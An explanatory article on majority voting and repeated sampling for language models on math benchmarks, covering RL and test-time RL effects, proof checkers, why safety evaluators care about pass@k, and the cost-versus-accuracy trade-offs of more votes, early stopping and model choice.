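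On these problems, RL did what a large vote does when the most common answer is wrong. But among problems that the starting model had solved only once in 128 to 256 attempts, and that didn't collapse, the median problem became 2 to 7 times as likely to be solved, depending on the model. The right answer to these problems was almost certainly not the most common one before RL, so RL does more than turn maj@k into pass@1.

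In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the effect of RL by training a model on its own correct solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B originally scored 62.6% on MATH-500. Training it on its own correct solutions to other problems raised this only to 63.4%, while RL raised it to 74.8%. Training the original model on the RL model's solutions worked almost as well as RL, raising the score to 74.2%. RL apparently improved the solutions themselves, not just how often they were correct, although the original model might occasionally have written similar ones.

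The same experiment shows why coverage poorly predicts what RL will bring out. On the training problems, RL added 36.6 points where the original model had been right in 65 to 128 of 256 attempts, but only 0.6 points where it had been right in 1 to 4. This is probably because training drew only a few attempts at a time, and a problem had no effect on the model if all of them were wrong.

### Training on the majority answer

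A model can also train on its own votes. In *TTRL* (short for test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each test problem 64 times and treated the most common answer as correct. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the samples that gave that answer. The training did not use the official answers.

The trained models often did better on a single attempt than the original models did with a vote. On a set of AMC problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's single-sample accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than its 16-sample vote accuracy before training. Zuo and colleagues report that the trained 7B version's single attempts also beat its original 64-sample vote on every test. On AIME 2024, the 7B model's votes got 37% of the problems right at the start of training, and its single attempts averaged 40.2% at the end, a difference of about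 one problem.

On a single problem, rewarding the majority answer can only make that answer more common. To score higher than its original majority vote, a model has to improve on problems where that vote was wrong, so what it learns from other problems must carry over to these.

Some of what carried over was probably formatting. In Zuo and colleagues' tests, which stopped responses at 3,072 tokens, the 1.5B model scored 32.7% on MATH-500 before training on its own votes and 73.0% after. Kim and colleagues measured 62.6% for the original model on the same test. If their figure is the right baseline, about three quarters of the apparent gain disappears. On the easiest problems, the average response fell from 2,339 tokens to 624 after training, which suggests that the original model often kept writing until it reached the limit. Unfinished and unreadable answers would have lowered the accuracy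 of its original votes as well.

A model that already reasoned and formatted well is a fairer test. Zuo and colleagues trained the 8B Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, raising its single-attempt score on AIME 2024 from 51.7% to 69.2%. DeepSeek had reported 80.0% for the original model with 64 votes. Training therefore achieved much of the gain from voting in a single attempt, but the score remained below the 64-vote result.

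The method can work even when the majority answer is often wrong. Zuo and colleagues found that at the start of training on AIME, only 37% of the majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were. If a wrong answer leads with 17% of the samples and the right answer has 5%, the other 78% are also wrong and correctly get no reward. But the 92% figure overstates how good the rewards are, because on such a problem the model is rewarded only for wrong answers.

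Later papers focus on this weakness. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer earns rewards and gains votes round after round, and uses external tools to check answers before rewarding them. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the leading answer's share of the vote and how often the lead changes, to intervene before the right answer disappears. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates cases where the model's most probable answer is wrong from cases where a small sample happened to favor a different answer, and taking more samples can fix only the second kind.

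### Three meanings of capability

Much of the disagreement about hidden capability is about what the word means.

The case for judging a model by one attempt is that recognising a right answer is part of solving a problem. We wouldn't normally say a student can do a problem if they hand in ten different answers and one of them is right. A single attempt includes any checking the model does itself, and it is what most users get. Reliability matters even more in long tasks, where one wrong step can spoil the result.

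Correct answers found by voting arguably count as part of a model's capability, because anyone willing to take more samples can get them. Blind guessing contributes almost nothing on AIME, and a large vote usually gives the same result when repeated. The training experiments also show that a model can learn to achieve at least part of the voting gain in a single sample, without any new information about the answers. On this view, the 1B model can solve about 45% of MATH-500, and one attempt per problem is an inefficient way to use it.

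Those who count any solution a model can reach as capability would point out that some problems need solving only once. A mathematician who gets a valid proof doesn't care that the first 500 attempts failed. But a majority vote discards the right answer unless it is the most common one. Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) proved in *Best-of-Majority* that this can happen however many samples the model takes, even if the user may submit several of the most common answers. A model could give each of several wrong answers slightly more often than the right one.

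This last view depends on having a way to recognise a correct answer. Without one, 88% coverage on MATH-500 means only that the right answer is probably among the 256 attempts.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker makes coverage usable because the user can sample until a proof passes and ignore the failures. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, the model writes a complete proof, and the checker accepts it only if every step follows. Luck also matters much less, since a blind guess can hit a three-digit answer but has almost no chance of producing a long valid proof.

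Brown and colleagues tested this on 130 competition problems stated in Lean. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved more of them with repeated sampling than the much stronger GPT-4o did with one attempt. Coverage was the success rate on these problems, but on ordinary MATH problems the same model's coverage was more than twice the success rate that any selection method could achieve.

The checker verifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement it was given. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. When a contest question asks for a number, the model has to propose the number and prove that it is right.

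AI developers now use proof checkers for research mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of new results from an internal model, with Lean versions of many of the proofs. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. OpenAI also released statistics on how many problems the model had attempted. These are essential for estimating how likely the model is to solve the next problem, though they don't affect whether a proof is valid.

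### Why safety evaluators worry about underestimates

Safety evaluators test whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as by breaking into computer systems. The model's developer may add unnecessary safeguards if they overestimate it, or release something dangerous if they underestimate it. Evaluators therefore want to know what a determined user could get out of the model, which can be far more than it achieves in an average single attempt.

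A user who can try again and test the results can succeed at a rate close to pass@k. Yang calculates that a task with a 1% success rate per attempt has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. An attacker can often tell whether an attack on a test system has worked, just as a proof checker can verify a proof. The single-attempt rate is a better guide when each failure is expensive or likely to alert the target.

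A model that fails every attempt at a problem may still be able to solve it with more attempts. Kim and colleagues note that if a model fails all 256 attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is still about 1.2%. At that rate, 1,000 attempts would almost certainly include a success.

Taking more samples is only one way to improve a model's results. Better prompts, more tool use and further training can raise its success rate on each attempt, and other people may find these improvements after the evaluation. The MathArena team found with DeepSeek-v3.2 that a low limit on code runs can hide much of what a model can do.

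But pass@k is useful as a cautious estimate only if the answers are hard to guess. On a question with four options, ten blind guesses include the right answer 94% of the time, so a high pass@10 on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge is almost no evidence that the model is dangerous.

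## What more samples cost and what they buy

A vote among k samples costs roughly k times as much as a single answer. Model providers charge one price for each token the model reads and a higher price for each token it writes, including its chain of thought. If the prompt has P tokens, the average response has L tokens, and the two prices are c_in and c_out, a vote on one problem costs

k × (P × c_in + L × c_out)

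All k samples start from the same prompt, so a system can process it once and reuse the result. The cost then falls to P × c_in + k × L × c_out.

Sharing the prompt among samples saves very little on contest problems. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to *PCF All The Way Down* (2026), which itemises the AI work behind it, so a 200-token problem costs $0.0008 to read and a 10,000-token solution costs $0.20 to write. Sharing mattered more when solutions were short and prompts contained solved examples. Lewkowycz and colleagues limited Minerva to 1,024 input tokens and 512 output tokens. At Opus 5.5 prices, the prompt would make up 29% of the cost of a sample that reached both limits, and sharing it among 64 samples would reduce the total cost by 28%.

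### The price of a vote on AIME

Current models typically use about 10,000 tokens on an AIME problem. Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard, last updated in April 2026, gives token counts for nine of its top ten models, and they range from 7,740 to 28,710 per question.

*The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) measured the cost of running several models on the 30 problems of AIME 2026. The table scales up those single-answer costs and adds estimates for two newer models, assuming 10,000 tokens per response and ignoring the prompt.

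| Model | Basis | One response | 30 problems, k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Measured | $0.023 | $0.70 | $5.57 | $44.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Measured | $0.070 | $2.10 | $16.80 | $134.36 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Estimated | $0.10 | $3.00 | $24.00 | $192.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Estimated | $0.20 | $6.00 | $48.00 | $384.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Measured | $0.216 | $6.47 | $51.80 | $414.37 |

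A single 15-question paper would cost about half as much.

Fable 5 solved all 30 problems in Moon's one run. Another 63 samples per problem would have cost about $408 and could not have improved that score. Terra solved 28, so voting could have raised its score by two at most.

The extra samples don't have to take much extra time, because they can all run at once. But the vote can't happen until the slowest one finishes. Suppose that 5% of a model's responses to a problem take more than five minutes. The chance of waiting that long is 5% with one sample, 34% with 8 and 96% with 64.

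Running samples in parallel also requires enough hardware. Nitarach had one GPU and five hours for the 50 problems of AIMO 3, or six minutes per problem, so extra samples took time as well as computing power.

### Where the gains level off

Minerva reached 97% of its large-k accuracy with 64 votes on MATH and with 16 on GSM8K. The 62B model scored 43.4% on MATH with 256 votes, so the last 192 samples per problem added only about 1.3 points.

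Reasoning models also get much of their gain from the first few votes. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, tested five open models on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. Their two-vote scores are equivalent to single-sample accuracy, and increasing the number of votes to 16 added 9.6 to 16.0 points. The 32B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained 13.1 points, from 59.8% to 72.9%. DeepSeek's own test of that model, with 64 votes on AIME 2024 alone, showed a gain of 10.7 points, so there is no sign that the extra votes helped it much. The 1.5B version may benefit from more votes, since it gained 16.0 points with 16 votes in Zeng and colleagues' test and 23.8 with 64 in DeepSeek's.

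When Hariri and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, eight votes achieved about three quarters of the gain from 80.

On one group of tests, Althoubi found that eight votes raised accuracy by 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 points for non-reasoning models. But the reasoning models started at 95% to 96% and the others at 84% to 90%, so the two gains were similar as a share of the remaining errors, roughly a fifth to a third.

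Voting among very few samples may not be worth the cost. In *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), voting among three samples roughly tripled the cost but lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on GPQA and by 0.2 points on Winogrande, a test of common-sense language understanding. The paper attributes the drops to voting amplifying sampling noise, which is doubtful because combining samples normally reduces noise. The drops could also have come from chance or from wrong answers that the model gives often.

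### What each extra problem costs

Going from k₁ to k₂ votes adds k₂ − k₁ samples per problem. If each sample costs c and accuracy rises by Δ, then

cost of each extra problem solved = (k₂ − k₁) × c / Δ

Each doubling of k adds twice as many samples as the previous doubling. If every doubling raised accuracy by the same amount, the number of added samples per additional problem solved would double each time. In practice the accuracy gains usually shrink, so this number grows even faster.

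Suppose that a model always solves 18 of 30 problems, solves 8 others 80% of the time, 2 others 60% of the time and 1 other 30% of the time, and never solves the last. Each problem has one possible wrong answer, and each sample costs $0.10, as in the estimate for GPT-6 Sol. Odd numbers of votes avoid ties:

| Votes | Problems solved, on average | Cost of the test | Cost of each extra problem solved |
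|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.90 | $3 | – |
| 3 | 26.68 | $9 | $8 |
| 7 | 27.28 | $21 | $20 |
| 15 | 27.59 | $45 | $77 |
| 31 | 27.75 | $93 | $296 |
| 63 | 27.89 | $189 | $681 |

After 15 votes, more votes barely improve accuracy on the problems with an 80% solve rate. Nearly all the later samples go to the two problems with a 60% solve rate and to problems where more votes can't help.

In real results, the number of responses needed to solve one more problem rises even more steeply. When Hariri and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking 120 problems, going from 1 vote to 8 took 840 extra responses and solved about 2.5 more problems, or roughly 330 responses for each. Going from 8 votes to 80 took another 8,640 responses and solved about 0.7 more, or roughly 12,000 for each.

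### Spending the money on a better model

When computation is limited, votes from a small model can give better results than a few answers from a larger one. Wu and colleagues compared the 7B and 34B versions of Llemma, an open mathematics model, on MATH-500. With equal computation, the 7B model scored higher until it reached 128 samples. That many samples take about as much computation as 26 from the 34B model, since computation per token is roughly proportional to model size. Beyond that point, the 7B model had levelled off while the 34B model was still improving. Their main experiments weighted each vote by a second model's score for the solution, so the crossover may come at a different point with plain voting.

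Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, found that extra computation at answer time could let a small model beat one 14 times its size on problems the small model already solved some of the time.

Minerva's results look similar, but they compare unequal amounts of computation. The 62B model's majority vote over 256 samples used about 30 times as much computation as the single 540B answer it beat. With the computation used for that one answer, the 62B model could have produced only eight or nine samples.

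With commercial models, the choice of model can matter far more than the number of votes. These figures combine Vals AI's scores on AIME 2024 and 2025 with its token counts and prices, treating every token as output:

| Model | Single-sample accuracy | Tokens per question | Price per million tokens | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast (Reasoning) | 91.3% | 8,780 | $0.50 | $0.004 |
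| gpt-oss-120b | 92.6% | 17,750 | $0.60 | $0.011 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.0% | 37,330 | $0.30 | $0.011 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98.1% | 10,690 | $12 | $0.128 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 29,200 | $15 | $0.438 |

The larger gpt-oss model cost no more than the smaller one, because it generated fewer than half as many tokens. A user could have bought about 100 answers from Grok 4 Fast for the price of one from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was only one point more accurate.

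One Gemini answer cost as much as 29 from Grok 4 Fast. Voting would have had to eliminate 79% of Grok's errors to match Gemini's score. It eliminated only 35% to 47% of errors in the results discussed earlier from o1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.6, so Gemini was probably the better purchase for someone who needed the highest accuracy. However, these contests were public long before the tests, so memorization may have raised some of the scores.

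### Spending it on longer reasoning

Longer reasoning can improve accuracy much more per token than voting does if the model was trained to use the extra length. For gpt-oss-20b, a single medium-effort response was more accurate than a majority vote over 80 low-effort responses and used less than a tenth as many tokens.

Forcing a model to continue after it has finished is less effective. Zeng and colleagues removed the final answer from solutions to AIME problems, added "Wait" or "Alternatively", and let the model continue, repeating this 40 times. The 32B distilled model improved at first and then levelled off. QwQ got steadily worse because it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. When the 32B model started with a wrong answer, it kept that answer in 72% of its revisions.

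At the same number of tokens, separate samples gave higher coverage than repeated revision for both models. For the 32B model, however, revision was more accurate on small budgets, because going from one vote to two does not improve accuracy. Voting was more accurate on larger budgets. Token counts understate how much computation revision takes, because the model has to process more earlier text for each new token in a long solution.

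In the same tests, token limits below about 16,000 substantially lowered accuracy on AIME, and raising the limit beyond that helped less and less. If a model's responses often reach the limit, it is probably better to raise the limit before sampling more votes.

### Stopping once the leader is safe

A system can save money by stopping once the remaining votes can't change the result. In a 64-sample vote, 33 matching answers are enough, because the other 31 samples can't outnumber them. This rule never saves more than about half the samples.

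Adaptive-Consistency, which Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues introduced in *Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023), saves more samples by accepting a small risk. After each sample, it estimates the probability that the model is more likely to give the leading answer than the runner-up, and it stops when this probability reaches a threshold such as 95%.

The calculation ignores all the other answers. Let p be the leader's share of the votes that go to the top two, and assume at the start that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n matching answers and no others, the probability that p is above one half is

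1 − (1/2)^(n+1)

This probability is 93.8% after three matching answers and 96.9% after four, so the rule stops at four. If one early answer disagrees, the rule continues at five votes to one (93.8%) and stops at six to one (96.5%). On a problem that is easy for the model, the rule may therefore use 4 samples instead of 64.

Aggarwal and colleagues reported using up to 7.9 times fewer samples, with an average loss in accuracy of less than 0.1%. The loss comes from problems where the first few samples are misleading. If the right answer has a probability of 60% and a single wrong answer has 40%, the first four samples are all wrong 2.6% of the time, and the rule then stops with the wrong answer. The rule also stops early with a wrong answer when the model gives that answer much more often than the right one, but a full vote would fail on those problems too.

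Taking fewer samples for easy problems can reduce the cost by a much smaller percentage than the number of samples, because easy problems tend to have short, cheap solutions. In Moon's test, the median Fable 5 response cost $0.10, but one cost $1.99, which was 31% of the total for all 30 problems. Suppose that 20 problems cost $0.05 per sample and 10 harder ones cost $0.50. Taking 4 samples for each easy problem and 64 for each hard one, instead of 64 for every problem, reduces the number of samples by 63% but the cost by only 16%.

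Early stopping can also take longer, because the system needs some answers before it can determine whether to generate more. Sampling in batches of four or eight limits the delay.

A better rule would stop sampling on problems where more votes won't help. Bahuguna looked for a way to identify these problems from a few samples, but neither agreement among the samples nor token entropy worked for small models on GPQA.

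### Cutting off doubtful solutions

Deep Think with Confidence (DeepConf), introduced by Fu, Wang and colleagues in 2025, saves tokens within each sample. The system first generates a small batch of complete solutions and measures the model's confidence over successive stretches of text. Confidence is high when the model concentrates its probability on a few possible next tokens. The system uses this batch to set a threshold, then stops generating any later solution whose confidence falls below it. It takes a vote over the remaining solutions, giving more weight to the more confident ones.

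Fu and colleagues reported using up to 84.7% fewer tokens than full voting on hard tests such as AIME 2025. Their votes used up to 512 samples, which left a lot of room to cut tokens, so the reduction is likely to be smaller for someone who takes eight samples.

The method may have done better than Bahuguna's signals because it measures confidence stretch by stretch, while those signals can miss a brief loss of confidence in the middle of a long calculation. But a model can be confident throughout a wrong solution. A strict threshold then removes right answers with lower confidence and makes the wrong one more likely to win.

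### Preferring shorter solutions

When a model solves the same problem several times, its right solutions tend to be shorter than its wrong ones. Zeng and colleagues found this on four tests for all six models they compared. One likely reason is that a model having trouble with a problem keeps revising its work.

They used this finding to adjust the vote. If answer i has cᵢ votes and its solutions average lᵢ tokens, its score is

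sᵢ = cᵢ / log lᵢ

The answer with the highest score wins. With two samples, the method simply picks the shorter solution whenever the answers differ. The table gives their AIME results:

| Model | Plain vote, 2 samples | Shorter of 2 | Plain vote, 16 samples | Length-adjusted vote, 16 samples | Shortest of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-32B | 59.8% | 62.2% | 72.9% | 73.8% | 62.0% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 58.9% | 60.4% | 71.8% | 71.6% | 62.0% |
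| R1-Distill-1.5B | 24.0% | 27.6% | 40.0% | 42.2% | 26.2% |
| QwQ | 41.8% | 40.2% | 51.3% | 50.9% | 40.9% |
| LIMO | 56.7% | 60.9% | 68.9% | 70.0% | 62.2% |

With 16 samples, the adjusted vote did better than a plain one for three models and slightly worse for two. The largest gain was 2.2 points, or two problems out of 90, though Zeng and colleagues describe the adjusted vote as substantially better.

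The effect is small because the formula uses the logarithm of the average length. Doubling that length from 8,000 tokens to 16,000 raises the logarithm by only 7.7%, so an answer with 8 long solutions still beats one with 7 solutions half as long. With 16 samples and a twofold difference in length, the adjustment can only break ties.

This method improves the choice of answer but doesn't reduce the compute needed, since the model still has to finish every solution. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) reduced it in *Don't Overthink it* by starting k solutions at once, stopping the rest when the first m finished, and taking a vote among those m. With m = 1, their system matched or beat majority voting on small compute budgets while using up to 40% fewer reasoning tokens. With m = 3, it beat majority voting on all compute budgets and took up to 33% less time.

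Making m too small can reduce accuracy. In Zeng and colleagues' results, the shortest of 16 solutions was less accurate than a full vote for every model, by 6.7 to 13.8 points. Stopping early also favours quick mistakes. In Moon's test, Sonnet 5 sometimes gave a wrong answer to one problem for less than a tenth of a cent, while its one correct solution cost $0.39. A system that accepted the first response to finish would probably have returned a wrong answer.

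### How fast prices fall

Even an expensive vote can soon become affordable. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks. It estimates that this cost falls about 13-fold a year overall and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. At the mathematics rate, a 64-fold fall takes 17 to 18 months, so a score that now requires 64 votes and $192 would then cost about $3.

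The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new. Roodman and Bye estimate that it falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later.

Other measures show much slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost per correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500 but only 3.23-fold on AIME 2024. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that quality-adjusted token prices roughly halved each year. But the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens. Leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination changed Zhu's estimated rate of decline by two thirds, though it hardly changed the ranking of models.

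These findings are compatible. Someone who needs a fixed level of accuracy can keep switching to the cheapest model that reaches it, as Roodman and Bye's measure assumes, but someone who always buys the newest reasoning model may see no saving per task.

### Reporting cost with the score

A score is easier to interpret when it is reported with the number of samples, the tokens per response and the total cost. Token counts let others recalculate the cost when prices change or someone has made a mistake.

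*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows how useful it can be to report spending limits with scores. It gave each of five models one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. The evaluators later found that the true costs were 1.8 to 2.0 times what their system had recorded, so they recalculated the cost of every attempt from its token counts. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra had disproved one conjecture at a true cost of $405. Because this was over the limit, they excluded the result from the main score, which left Astra with two conjectures resolved and the other models with none.

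Token use per response can be misleading without the score. In *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 22,200 output tokens per response, compared with 37,100 for GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum setting. But Gemini solved 3 problems to Sol's 15, so it used 836,000 tokens per solved problem, compared with Sol's 322,000. Cost per solved problem can also be misleading, because it favours cheap models that solve only the easy problems. In Moon's test, Terra cost $0.025 per correct answer and Fable 5 cost $0.216, but Terra missed two problems that Fable solved.

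The exact settings also belong in the report. High effort is the default according to Sonnet 5's documentation, yet Moon's requests cost 15% more with high effort set explicitly. Moon detected no difference in accuracy. The explicit requests always went first in the queue, which may have affected their cost.

A complete entry for a vote might read: "AIME 2026, 30 problems, maj@8, ties broken at random, 10,000 tokens per response, $24 at November 2026 prices." Adding the single-sample accuracy of the same 240 responses would show readers how much the other seven votes changed accuracy.
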